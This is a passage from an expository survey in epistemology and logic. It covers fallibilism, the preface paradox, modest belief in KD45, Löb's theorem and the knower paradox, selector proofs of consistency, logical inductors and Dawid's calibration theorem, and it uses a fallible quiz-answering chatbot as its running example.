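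Besides explaining concessive sentences, fallibilists have to say how good someone's grounds must be for knowledge, and Climenhaga argues that any line short of certainty is arbitrary. Going from a probability of 0.89 to 0.90 is a change of degree, whereas going from not knowing to knowing seems to be a change in kind. Some fallibilists accept that knowledge comes in degrees. Larrauri Pertierra, in *Epistemic Closure Violation and Doxastic Modellability*, describes a view on which "know" is a broad term covering many grades of support, and speakers switch to phrases like "pretty sure" when the grade matters.

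Infallibilists still have to avoid scepticism. Some recent infallibilists do so without contextualism, by counting more things as evidence. On their view, if Ann sees a laptop, her evidence is that there is a laptop there, not just that there seems to be one, and this evidence entails that there is a laptop. Someone with a perfect hallucination of a laptop has weaker evidence, although she cannot tell the difference.

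Brown objects that this makes known facts evidence for themselves. In *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio; Goldberg; Greco; Kelp, Carter and Simion; Littlejohn* (2022), she imagines asking a friend for his evidence that the government lifted coronavirus restrictions too early. He cannot answer by just repeating the claim. Timothy Williamson, one of the infallibilists she has in mind, replies that on the usual probabilistic account, evidence for a claim is whatever raises its probability. He points out that any uncertain claim raises its own probability to 1. Brown answers that Williamson still has to explain why the friend's reply is so obviously useless.

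She also argues that concessive sentences are as much a problem for infallibilists as for fallibilists. McGlynn found many of her criticisms of Williamson persuasive but doubted that every infallibilist who avoids both scepticism and contextualism has to hold a view like Williamson's. If McGlynn is right, her objection about evidence does not refute other forms of infallibilism.

Fallibilists can also keep their view and stop using the disputed sentence. They can say "I know it's Canberra, though the atlas I got it from has a few misprints", which expresses what they believe and does not sound contradictory.

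### Knowing something that you probably do not know

A person's evidence can make p certain and still make it probable that she does not *know* p. Williamson (2013) gives models of this in *Very Improbable Knowing*. He counts everything a person knows as her evidence. If all possible worlds start out equally likely, the probability of a claim on her evidence is the share of her open worlds (those consistent with what she knows) in which the claim is true.

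For example, the photograph shows 80 people, and the margin for error is 5. Let r be the claim that the number of people is between 75 and 85.

1. For all the system knows, the number is anything from 75 to 85. That makes 11 open worlds.
2. r is true in all 11, so the system knows r, and r has a probability of 1 on its evidence.
3. If the number were 81, the system would know only that it was between 76 and 86. It would not know r, because it could not rule out 86.
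4. If the number were 79, it could not rule out 74. The same reasoning applies to every number except 80, so the system knows r in only one of the 11 worlds.
5. The probability on its evidence that it knows r is therefore 1/11, or about 9%.

With a margin of 50, the figure would be 1/101, or about 1%. Williamson proves that in models of this general kind, the probability that you know something can be any fraction between 0 and 1, even when you do know it.

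This makes "I know r, but I probably don't know it" true, though nobody could sensibly say it. "I know r, but r might be false" is not true, since the probability that r is false is zero. Such a system may look to itself much like one that is merely guessing. Williamson suggests that philosophers who overlook this possibility may find sceptical arguments more plausible than they should, because they mistake evidence that someone doesn't know that she knows for evidence that she doesn't know.

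*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, which discusses a version of the model with a clock, objects that the model needs unusual assumptions about what looks like an ordinary observational error. One such assumption is that the range the system knows is always centred on the true number. But someone who looks at a crowd of 80 may well say "78, give or take 5". And if the system could tell exactly which range it knew, it could take the midpoint and get the number right every time.

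### When may a speaker state something flatly?

When asked a question, most people just give the answer, such as "It's Canberra", without saying "I know". According to the *knowledge norm* of assertion, a speaker should assert something only if she knows it. The *certainty norm* requires her to be certain of it.

If "might" means "for all I know", the knowledge norm explains why "It's Canberra, but it might not be" sounds bad. A speaker who is entitled to assert the first half knows that it is Canberra, which makes the second half false. But suppose Dougherty and Rysiew are right that "it might not be" only requires a probability above zero that it isn't. Then someone could know that it is Canberra and be entitled to assert both halves, but the sentence would still sound terrible. Dodd, in *Confusion about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, lists the rejection of the knowledge norm among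 the many conclusions philosophers have drawn from concessive sentences.

The certainty norm does better here only if certainty is defined very strictly. In the stricter of two senses that Dougherty and Rysiew distinguish, which they take from Peter Unger, being certain means that no possible evidence could affect your confidence. Hardly anyone is certain of anything in this sense, so hardly anyone could properly assert anything. In the looser sense, being certain means having no serious doubt, which is compatible with a small chance of error, so a speaker could again be entitled to both halves of the sentence.

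Neither norm explains why "Suppose that it's Canberra, but it might not be" also sounds wrong, because people can suppose things they neither know nor feel certain of. Worsnip takes this point from Seth Yalcin, and it favours an explanation like Worsnip's, based on how "might" works.

The knowledge norm therefore seems the more reasonable of the two, but a speaker cannot always tell whether she is obeying it. In the photograph example, the norm allows the system to say "between 75 and 85", even though on its evidence there is a 91% chance that it does not know this.

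### A chatbot that can make mistakes

Suppose the system is a chatbot that displays the notice "This chatbot can make mistakes" above its answer, "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Whether the notice and the answer are consistent depends on how one reads the notice.

| The notice means | Under the knowledge norm | Under the strict certainty norm |
|---|---|---|
| "Some of the chatbot's answers are wrong" | coherent if it knows this answer | coherent if it is certain of this answer |
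| "Its evidence does not guarantee this answer" | coherent if fallibilism is true | incoherent |
| "For all it knows, this answer is wrong" | incoherent | incoherent |

The first reading is the most natural, since "can make mistakes" describes a general capacity. A chatbot that gets one question in a thousand wrong can make mistakes, and it may still know the capital of Australia. (Whether it could stand by all its answers together is a harder question, known as the preface paradox.)

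The notice also comes from the company that runs the chatbot, and nobody there has checked this particular answer. For all the company knows, the answer is wrong, even if the chatbot knows that it is right. Two speakers with different information can disagree about what might be true without either being incoherent. But the company could not coherently add that the chatbot *knows* the capital is Canberra, because that would commit the company to the answer too.

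On Lewis's view, the effect of the notice depends on whether anyone pays attention to it. A user who has seen it so often that she no longer thinks about it can truly say that the chatbot knows the capital. But if a friend asks whether the chatbot might have confused Canberra with Sydney, she has to take that possibility seriously until she can rule it out.

On any reading, the notice does not entitle the chatbot to state a guess as a fact. Suppose it has a credence of 0.99 that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 0.6 that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana, and states both flatly. The answer about Kazakhstan breaks both norms, even though it happens to be right. The notice applies equally to both answers, so users cannot tell from it which one to check. If the chatbot said "I think it's Astana, but I might be wrong", they would know to check that one.

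## Can you coherently believe that none of your beliefs is mistaken?

Some authors admit in a preface that their book contains errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that the beliefs of such an author cannot all be true. She believes every sentence in her book, or she would not have written it. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one sentence in this one is false. If the book consists of the sentences s₁ to sₙ, she believes each of them and also believes ¬(s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ). She still seems reasonable, even though she can see that these beliefs are inconsistent.

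This is the preface paradox. Unlike "I know it, but I might be wrong", it does not depend on the word "might", so no theory of what "might" means will solve it, as Makinson pointed out. The author sounds no better if she drops the admission. A philosopher would seem rash if he announced that all his present philosophical views were correct, and sensible if he expected some to turn out wrong.

### The arithmetic of many answers

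Suppose the system that answered 100 factual questions has a credence of 0.99 in each answer. Suppose also that its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 100 answers are right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one is probably wrong.

Errors are often not independent, and then the figure of 99% per answer settles very little:

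| Where the errors come from | Chance that all 100 answers are right |
|---|---|
| Somebody has planted exactly one error at random in the list | 0% |
| Each answer has its own separate 1% risk | 37% |
| All the answers come from one atlas, which has a 1% chance of being a forgery with every entry wrong | 99% |

Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of at least one error is between 0.01, the risk for a single answer, and 1, the sum of the 100 separate risks (100 × 0.01).

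In all three cases, the system gets one answer wrong on average. With the atlas, it usually gets none wrong and very occasionally gets all 100 wrong. So a system whose mistakes come in clumps has more reason to believe that its whole list is correct than an equally accurate system whose mistakes are scattered.

To be 95% confident in a whole list of 100 answers, a system whose errors are independent must be about 99.95% confident in each one (0.95^(1/100)). That allows one mistake in roughly 2,000 answers. The same figure is enough if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the individual risks, and 100 risks of 0.05% add up to 5%. For 1,000 answers, the system would need to be about 99.995% confident in each.

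If you learn that the list contains an error, you still have little idea which answer is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the Canberra answer is wrong rises only from 1% to 0.01/0.63, or about 1.6%. This is why Makinson's author can admit to an error without withdrawing any particular sentence.

All these credences obey the laws of probability. The paradox arises only when the author believes each sentence outright, as people usually do.

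### An ideal believer trusts each of its beliefs

If the ideal believer of KD45 believes each of 100 answers, it also believes that all 100 are right, because its beliefs are closed under logical consequence. It therefore cannot consistently make the admission in the author's preface, that at least one is wrong.

Negative introspection is what makes it trust itself even about propositions on which it has no opinion. "I am not mistaken about p" is equivalent to Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p is true", and B(Bp → p) is a theorem of KD45 for every p:

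1. Suppose the agent believes p. Then it also believes Bp → p, by the three-line proof with B in place of K.
2. Suppose instead that the agent does not believe p. By negative introspection for belief, it believes ¬Bp. This also entails Bp → p, because an "if … then" statement of this kind is true whenever its first half is false. So the agent again believes Bp → p.
3. The agent either believes p or doesn't, so it believes Bp → p in any case.

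In terms of possible worlds, this corresponds to secondary reflexivity, which means that if a world fits the agent's beliefs, it also fits the beliefs the agent has *in that world*.

Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, wanted an ideal believer that admits to being wrong about something. People have held many rational beliefs that turned out to be false, and the history of science is full of them, so it seems reasonable to infer that some of our present beliefs are false too. Steinsvold expresses this as the *axiom of epistemic modesty*:

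B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p)

Here ∃p means "there is a proposition p such that", and ∀p means "for every proposition p". These *propositional quantifiers* generalise about propositions as "someone" and "everyone" generalise about people. According to the axiom, the agent believes that at least one of its beliefs is false but has no idea which.

In the standard models, a proposition is a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true, and ∃p ranges over all such sets. Steinsvold proves that the axiom is then inconsistent with KD45:

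1. Suppose the axiom is true in some world w.
2. The agent's beliefs in w are consistent, so at least one world fits them. Call it z.
3. In w, the agent believes that it has a false belief. Whatever it believes in w is true in z, so in z it does have a false belief.
4. By secondary reflexivity, z fits what the agent believes in z.
5. So everything the agent believes in z is true in z, which contradicts line 3.

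The trouble comes from representing all of the agent's beliefs with a single set of possible worlds. The agent believes that the actual world is in that set, and all its beliefs are true in every world in the set. So it cannot hold each of its beliefs without also believing that they are all true.

### From each belief to all of them

There are two ways to generalise the theorem B(Bp → p), which differ only in the order of the symbols:

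- ∀pB(Bp → p): for every proposition, the agent believes that it is not mistaken about it.
- B∀p(Bp → p): the agent believes that it is not mistaken about any proposition.

The formula ∀pB(Bp → p) follows directly from the theorem. It means that, for each proposition p, the agent believes that if it believes p, then p is true. Steinsvold finds this unobjectionable, since the whole point of having a good enough justification is to be able to think that the belief is correct. The formula B∀p(Bp → p) means that the agent believes that all of its beliefs are true. Ding (2021), in *Propositional Quantification and Comparison in Modal Logic*, calls it "Immod", for immodesty.

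Getting from one to the other requires the *Barcan formula*, ∀pBφ → B∀pφ, which takes its name from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. It means that anyone who believes every instance of a claim also believes the generalisation. For a finite list of instances, closure already guarantees this. For an infinite list, the formula is an extra assumption. (Formal systems that try to assert their own soundness run into a similar gap.)

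Ding gives an example in which the assumption seems wrong. An endless series of fair coin tosses determines a number x between 0 and 1, and an agent believes a claim exactly when her credence in it is 1. The chance that x is 0.5, or any other particular number, is zero, so for each number, she believes that x is not that number. But she doesn't believe that x is none of the numbers between 0 and 1, because it has to be one of them. Exactly one of her beliefs that x is not a particular number is therefore false, and she can be certain of that.

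Ding does not regard the example as decisive, but it is a good reason to doubt that ideal believers must accept the Barcan formula. It assumes only that this agent's beliefs match her credences of 1, not that belief in general is reducible to credence. The agent is as confident as possible of each belief and her credences are coherent, but she would still be wrong to think that all her beliefs are true.

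Ding also shows that, given KD45 and the ordinary rules for quantifiers, the Barcan formula is equivalent to Immod together with a stronger form of positive introspection. Under this stronger form, an agent that believes every instance of a claim also believes that it believes every instance. Ding finds this plausible for an idealised agent, whose judgements about its own beliefs are supposed to be infallible, because combining infallible judgements introduces no risk of error. That leaves immodesty as the doubtful part of the formula.

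### A belief that makes itself true

Let E be "At least one of my beliefs is false", or ∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p). Anyone who believes E is right about it. Steinsvold gives a version of a proof that goes back to the philosopher Arthur Prior:

1. Suppose you believe E, but E is false.
2. Since E is false, you have no false beliefs, so everything you believe is true.
3. You believe E, so E is true, which contradicts line 1.

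The proof does not assume that you have any insight into your own mind, or even that your beliefs are consistent. The belief that *none* of your beliefs is false has no such guarantee of being true, because a single mistake about anything else makes it false and leaves you with two false beliefs instead of one.

A similar argument applies to ignorance. If your beliefs are consistent and you believe that there is some truth you don't believe, you are right. If you were wrong, you would believe every truth, including the truth that you believe every truth. That would contradict your belief that there is some truth you don't believe, so your beliefs would be inconsistent.

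So someone who believes E has beliefs that cannot all be true, whatever the world is like. But any two of those beliefs, or any million, may be consistent with each other. In the coin-tossing example, the agent's beliefs about x cannot all be true, but any finite number of them could be true together.

The proof works only if E is about all your beliefs, including E itself. Makinson's author writes only about the sentences in her book, so her belief in the preface could be false, because those sentences might all be true.

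### Models of a modest believer

Steinsvold found two ways to combine the modesty axiom with KD45. One changes the meaning of "there is a proposition", and the other changes the account of belief.

The changed quantifiers are called *bisimulation quantifiers*. Two models are bisimilar if they match in their basic facts and in what the agent believes, even though one may contain extra copies of some worlds. With a bisimulation quantifier, "there is a proposition p such that …" is true if a suitable p exists in some model that matches the original in everything except p. In the inconsistency proof, no set of worlds could represent a belief that was false at z, because z fitted the agent's beliefs at z. But one can now add a duplicate of z, with the same facts and the same beliefs, and treat the duplicate as actual while leaving it out of the worlds that fit those beliefs. If p is true everywhere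 except in the duplicate, the agent believes p there even though p is false.

This makes the axiom true, but it is hard to say what the agent is wrong about. The proposition p distinguishes a world from its exact copy, and nothing in the original model corresponds to that difference.

The other repair uses topology, a branch of mathematics that gives a general account of closeness, without changing the quantifiers. In Steinsvold's main example there are infinitely many worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true in all but finitely many of them. For any world x, the proposition "the actual world is not x" is true in every world except x, so the agent believes it even in x, where it is false. If two propositions are each false in only finitely many worlds, so is their conjunction, so the agent still believes the conjunction of any finite number of its beliefs. The model resembles Ding's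 example with the random number.

Alexandru Baltag and colleagues object that an agent of this kind has a false belief in every possible world. Steinsvold replies that this already follows from modesty by Prior's argument, so anyone who finds it unacceptable should reject the modesty axiom. He admits that the agent faces another difficulty because it rules out every complete description of the world, including the true one. He considers two suggestions, that complete descriptions are incoherent or that each has a negligible chance of being true.

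Steinsvold suspected that the two repairs lead to the same logic. Dekker (2023), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, proved this by finding a set of axioms that yields exactly the formulas valid under each repair. According to one of these axioms, for any claim there is a false proposition that the agent believes to be equivalent to it. If the agent is bound to believe the claim, as with "Either it is raining or it isn't", it must also believe the false proposition. Since it is provable that the agent has a false belief, the agent also believes that it has one.

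Ding's own models start with propositions, ordered by logical strength, instead of building them out of worlds, and mark some of them as the agent's beliefs. The agent believes that all its beliefs are true exactly when the conjunction of everything it believes is itself one of its beliefs. The agent is modest in some of these models and immodest in others. Ding also gives a complete set of axioms for the models and shows that a mechanical procedure can decide which formulas are valid. Ding's treatment of modesty seems better than Steinsvold's, whose logic makes it a law that every ideal believer is wrong about something.

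However, none of these repairs helps Makinson's author, because they all keep closure for finite lists. An agent that believes each of its 100 answers still believes that all 100 are right. Steinsvold's modest believer could write in a preface that it is mistaken about something, but it would have to add that the mistake is not in this book, unlike people who have learned modesty from having their books corrected. It would think the same about any other finite list of its beliefs.

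### Which assumption to give up

The philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected closure under conjunction, the principle that anyone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q can rationally believe "p and q". Rejecting it fits well with the Lockean thesis, which Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021) describe in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* as the view that a rational agent believes a proposition if and only if its probability is above some threshold.

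Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.95 and errors are independent. The system believes each of its 100 answers, because each has a 0.99 probability of being right. The probability that all of them are right is only 0.37, and the probability that at least one is wrong is 0.63, so the system believes neither. If it answers 300 questions instead, the probability of at least one error rises to just over 0.95. Like Makinson's author, the system then believes each answer and also believes that at least one is wrong.

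The main problem with this view is that it limits ordinary reasoning. People often combine premises, and on this view even two can be too many. If the system has a credence of 0.97 in each of two independent claims, its credence that both are true is 0.94, so it believes each claim but not the two together. Defenders can reply that long arguments from uncertain premises are risky, which is convincing for an argument with 100 premises but less so for one with two.

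Belief may also not be a matter of credence. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, argues that someone can rationally have a credence of 1 in a proposition without believing it. If so, no credence threshold could define belief. But one can reject closure under conjunction without accepting a threshold. Holliday's proposal about knowledge keeps closure for inferences from one premise and drops it for inferences from several. On this proposal, the system could know each of its 100 answers, and know of each that it is not mistaken, without knowing that the whole list is right.

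Even so, the author cannot know everything she believes. As Littlejohn (2024) notes, beliefs can all be knowledge only if they are consistent, because they all have to be true. If she knows every sentence in the book, her preface is false.

Makinson's tentative solution was to distinguish between a rational belief and a rational set of beliefs. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set is not, and she would have to change some of them to make it rational. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome", and it would mean giving up many true beliefs. If each of the system's 100 answers had an independent 1% chance of error, it would have to drop 95 of them to be 95% confident that the rest were all correct, and about 94 of the dropped answers would be true.

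Simon Evnine keeps closure. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2008 book *Epistemic Dimensions of Personhood*, he holds that believing a conjunction is normally the same as believing its parts, except when people divide their minds to avoid noticing a conflict. He also argues that rejecting closure would not rescue Makinson's author, since her beliefs are inconsistent whether or not she combines them, so the fault must lie elsewhere. Steinsvold mentions that Evnine had argued in 2001 that the belief expressed by the modesty axiom is not rational. In the 2008 book, Evnine adds that there is a limit to how fallible people can take themselves to be while still believing anything.

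The reviewer replies that closure could still make a bad situation worse, as it does for the author of a book with 300 sentences, each with an independent 1% risk of error. She can expect about three false beliefs even without closure. Closure adds the belief that all 300 sentences are true, which has a 5% chance of being correct, and the belief that they are all true and one of them is false, which cannot be correct. People also fail to combine their beliefs for innocent reasons. In the reviewer's example, Nick believes that there is a spare coat in the hall and that Nora needs a coat, but it doesn't occur to him to offer it to her. Admitting to three errors in 300 sentences is also far below the limit on how fallible people can take themselves to be.

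The most serious objection to keeping closure is that it can require people to believe things that are almost certainly false. Smith (2022), in *Risky belief*, defends closure for justified belief and accepts what he calls its "most alarming consequence", that one can be justified in believing something that is unlikely on one's evidence. If a system believed each of 1,000 independent answers with 99% confidence, closure would require it to believe that all of them were right, though the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000. It is hard to see what would justify that belief. Modest accounts of rational belief have a different problem, because they can lead people to doubt the accounts themselves. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, describes one response, which allows a person to rationally lose confidence in such an account while continuing to believe as it prescribes. Many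 philosophers deny that this combination can be rational.

Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, tries to avoid the choice by arguing that what a person believes depends on the context. While writing a chapter, the author believes what it contains. When she turns to the preface and thinks about her record of mistakes, she no longer believes every sentence outright, so her beliefs are consistent at any given time. The weakness of this account is that she may reread a sentence about Canberra while writing the preface and stand by both the sentence and the preface, without feeling that she has changed her mind about either.

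One could also describe the system using only credences, since a credence of 0.99 in each answer is consistent with a credence of 0.37 in the whole list. But knowing something implies believing it, so a system without beliefs could not make its original claim, "I know that it's Canberra", however high its credence was. It would also still have to decide which answers to give. On a quiz, it would have to write "Canberra" rather than "Canberra, 0.99", and by filling in all 100 blanks it would commit itself to 100 answers while expecting about one of them to be wrong.

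## Can a reasoner vouch for its own reliability?

A mathematician with 100 theorems seems better placed to vouch for her own reliability than a system with 100 quiz answers, because she has proved each theorem. If her axioms are true and her rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, none of her theorems is wrong. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to prove, by elementary reasoning about numbers, that the formal theories of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Most logicians take Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 to show that no such theory can prove that it is itself free of contradictions.

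### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a formal theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. PA can therefore express "PA proves p", written □p. According to Gödel's theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1), the formula that expresses its consistency. The same holds for any consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list and that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

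Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955: if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. The formula □p → p means "if PA proves p, then p is true" and is called a *reflection principle*. PA can prove it only for sentences that PA already proves, where it follows trivially from p. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own reflection principle for every sentence. Gödel's theorem is the case where p is 0 = 1.

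The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* relies on three facts about □, which match necessitation, closure and positive introspection:

- If PA proves p, then PA proves □p.
- PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- PA proves □p → □□p.

It also needs the *diagonal lemma*. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence s that PA proves equivalent to "s has this property". Now assume that PA proves □p → p. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

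1. s ↔ (□s → p). The diagonal lemma supplies this s, which amounts to "If PA proves this sentence, then p".
2. □s → □(□s → p), from line 1 by the first two facts.
3. □s → (□□s → □p), by the second fact again.
4. □s → □p, because □s implies □□s.
5. □s → p, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. s, because line 1 makes it equivalent to line 5.
7. □s, because PA has now proved s.
8. p, from lines 5 and 7.

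Reasoning almost identical to the proof of Löb's theorem appears to prove that Santa Claus exists, starting from "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes this argument, known as Curry's paradox. It is a paradox because "if p is true, then p" seems to hold for every p. Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove the corresponding statement about provability, "if p is provable in PA, then p" (□p → p), for every p, so Löb's argument gives a theorem instead of a paradox.

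Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, and nothing above suggests that PA is unreliable. A consistency proof inside PA would be poor evidence of its consistency anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

The ideal believer of KD45, by contrast, believes Bp → p for every p because of negative introspection, which PA lacks. If PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one is unprovable would prove PA consistent.

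### The knower paradox

Knowledge is supposed to be factive by definition, so a knower ought to be able to say that whatever it knows is true, even though PA cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that this assumption about knowers leads to a contradiction. They were studying the puzzle of a teacher who announces a test on a day that the students will not know in advance. When they reduced the possible days to zero, the announcement became a sentence about whether anybody knows that same sentence.

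Let g be "The system does not know this sentence". The derivation below follows Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*:

1. g ↔ ¬Kg, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kg → g, by factivity.
3. ¬Kg. If the system knew g, then g would be true by line 2, and the system would not know it by line 1.
4. g, from lines 1 and 3.
5. K(Kg → g). The system knows line 2, because it knows that knowledge is factive.
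6. Kg. Lines 3 and 4 derived g from line 2 with nothing but logic and arithmetic, so closure gives the system knowledge of g.
7. Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other.

The argument relies on factivity, knowledge of factivity, and closure. According to Jerzak, nobody seriously considers giving up factivity, so philosophers have argued over the other two. Closure is harder to reject here than in the preface paradox, because line 6 applies it to a single premise. Someone who rejects closure only for inferences from several premises still faces the contradiction.

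Provability in PA shows that one can consistently give up the other principle. What PA proves is true, and its theorems are closed under deduction, but PA does not prove □g → g for its own version of g. This result is odd for knowledge, because anyone who understands the word "know" seems to know that whatever the system knows is true. Yet for at least one sentence, the system itself would not know that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true.

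Jerzak keeps all three principles and changes the logic. Sentences can have the value 1, 0 or ½, and line 3 fails because a supposition that leads to a contradiction may have the value ½ instead of 0. The drawback is that familiar laws fail too. With the ordinary definition of "if", even "If the liar sentence is true, then it is true" has only the value ½. He finds the proposal plausible for ordinary language, but thinks its plausibility for mathematics depends on unresolved questions about what we could in principle prove.

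### Why the logics of belief escape

KD45 and the standard logics of knowledge avoid the paradox because nobody can write g in them. Their K and B are *operators*, which attach to a formula to make a longer one. No formula g can be ¬Kg, because it would have to be two symbols longer than itself. The paradox requires K to be a *predicate*, which attaches to the name of a sentence. *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* (2010) reports that Montague and Richmond Thomason took such paradoxes as a compelling reason to use only operators.

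But ordinary speech also treats knowledge as a predicate, as in "John didn't know the first thing he said yesterday". Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argues that philosophers have neglected predicates without good reason. Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, shows that modal logics, which use operators, are no safer than predicate treatments once they have the same means of self-reference.

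The medieval philosopher John Buridan's sentence "You do not believe this sentence" leads to a contradiction in KD45. Call the sentence b, and suppose that the agent believes the equivalence b ↔ ¬Bb. If the agent believes b, it believes that it does not believe b. By positive introspection it also believes that it does believe b, so its beliefs are inconsistent, which KD45 forbids. If the agent does not believe b, then by negative introspection it believes that it does not believe b. By the equivalence, it therefore believes b, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach (2024) finds that most standard logics of belief and knowledge have trouble with agents who can reason about such sentences.

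The logician Raymond Smullyan turned these results into puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In *Forever Undecided*, a native tells a visitor, "You will never know that I'm a knight." This leads to a paradox only if the visitor hears the statement and thinks about it, so Smullyan has to specify how well his visitors reason.

Suppose the native says instead, "You will never *believe* that I'm a knight", and the visitor is what Smullyan calls conceited: he believes that all his beliefs are true. The visitor reasons, "If he is a knave, his statement is false, so I will believe that he's a knight. But my beliefs are true, so he would be a knight, which is a contradiction. Therefore he is a knight." The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, which makes the native's statement false, so the native is a knave. The visitor reached this false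 belief by assuming that all his beliefs are true. Without that assumption, he could not have completed the argument and might have left the island with no false belief about the native.

### Ways around the theorems

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent. If we add to PA an axiom stating that PA is consistent, the new theory proves PA's consistency in one line, but it cannot prove its own. We can repeat this step forever, and even the union of all the resulting theories cannot prove its own consistency. Each step assumes more than the last, so a theory that contains PA will not reassure someone who doubts PA. These proofs are useful when we have independent reasons to trust the stronger theory.

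PA can also prove restricted reflection principles. For any particular proof t, PA proves "if t is a proof of p, then p". If t is a proof of p, then PA proves p, and the conditional follows. If it isn't, PA proves that it isn't, and the conditional again follows. PA also proves reflection for any theory that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms. But PA cannot in general prove "if there is *some* proof of p, then p".

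Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that consistency should be understood as a claim about each proof individually, and that PA can prove its own consistency in this sense. The consistency formula in Gödel's theorem instead begins with "for all x". In PA's unintended models, "all x" includes infinitely large "numbers" as well as the ordinary ones, and in some of these models one of the extra objects counts as a proof of 0 = 1. No such object codes a real proof, so Artemov thinks the formula is too strong.

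He replaces it with a *selector proof*, which consists of a computable procedure and a single PA proof that the procedure always works. Given any number n, the procedure produces a PA proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. When n codes a derivation, the procedure bounds the complexity of its formulas and uses the truth definition for that complexity to show that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation cannot be a proof of it.

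This is consistent with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because PA proves of each derivation that it does not end in a contradiction, but does not prove in a single formula that none of them does. Similarly, a reasoner can believe of each of its beliefs that it is true without believing that all of them are true. The Barcan formula would allow the inference from each to all, but it fails for provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula "x does not code a proof of a contradiction" as a counterexample.

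A selector proof is still weak evidence that PA is consistent. Artemov describes a contrived procedure that also passes the formal test. If n codes a proof of 0 = 1, the procedure uses that contradiction to prove whatever is needed, and otherwise it checks n directly. An inconsistent theory could pass in the same way. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring the procedure to come from a genuine informal argument, but then the reassurance comes from that argument. He replies that the Gödelian position also relies on informal judgement about which formula expresses consistency. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) gives a general result, first noted by Ignjatović, that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, so is W". This condition holds trivially when T and W are the same theory.

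Another approach is to claim high probability instead of certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) studies *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them as a theorem-proving program produces more results. By definition, no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against these probabilities while risking only a limited sum. Even if a logical inductor currently assigns a claim a low probability, its probability for the claim, given that it will later assign the claim more than 95%, is at least 95%.

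The self-referential sentence "My later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5" shows how this trust avoids paradox. If the later probability is known to be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a very low probability. If the later probability is only known to be extremely close to 0.5, the sentence could be true or false, and the inductor gives it a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust theorem therefore gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its later probabilities.

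This is the most useful positive result because it covers claims that nobody has proved yet. But it holds only in the limit, with no guaranteed time by which the inductor will trust itself as it should, and the known algorithms are far too slow for practical use. Trusting a later probability of 95% also means expecting to be wrong up to one time in twenty.

### Certain of being calibrated

Theories like PA can prove too little about their own reliability. Bayesians seem to have the opposite problem. A Bayesian's credences obey the laws of probability, and on learning E she changes her credence in A to P(A | E), which is P(A ∧ E)/P(E). In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that such an agent must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

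Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained. She must have credence 1 that, if there are infinitely many days with forecasts close to 80%, the share of rainy days among them will come to match her average forecast for them. The reason is roughly this:

1. Let f be her forecast, and let her error be 1 − f if it rains and −f if it doesn't. By her own credences, the expected error is f(1 − f) − (1 − f)f = 0, whatever the weather has been so far.
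2. Her errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most ¼. The average error over N days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for 100 days and 0.005 for 10,000.
3. By a version of the law of large numbers, the average error shrinks to zero with probability 1. The same goes for any selection of days that she could make in advance, such as those with forecasts near 80%.

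All these probabilities are the forecaster's own. Suppose Ann is sure that each day has an independent 90% chance of rain, and Bob is sure that the chance is 10%. Both are coherent, and each is certain that their own forecasts will be calibrated and the other's won't, though neither has checked the weather. Dawid's theorem gives no reason to believe either of them.

No evidence can lower a credence of 1. If P(A) = 1, then P(¬A) = 0, so P(¬A ∧ E) = 0 for any evidence E. If P(E) > 0, it follows that P(¬A | E) = 0 and P(A | E) = 1. After 1,000 dry days, Ann is still certain that her 90% forecasts will match the weather in the long run. She should also be willing to bet her house on this to win a penny.

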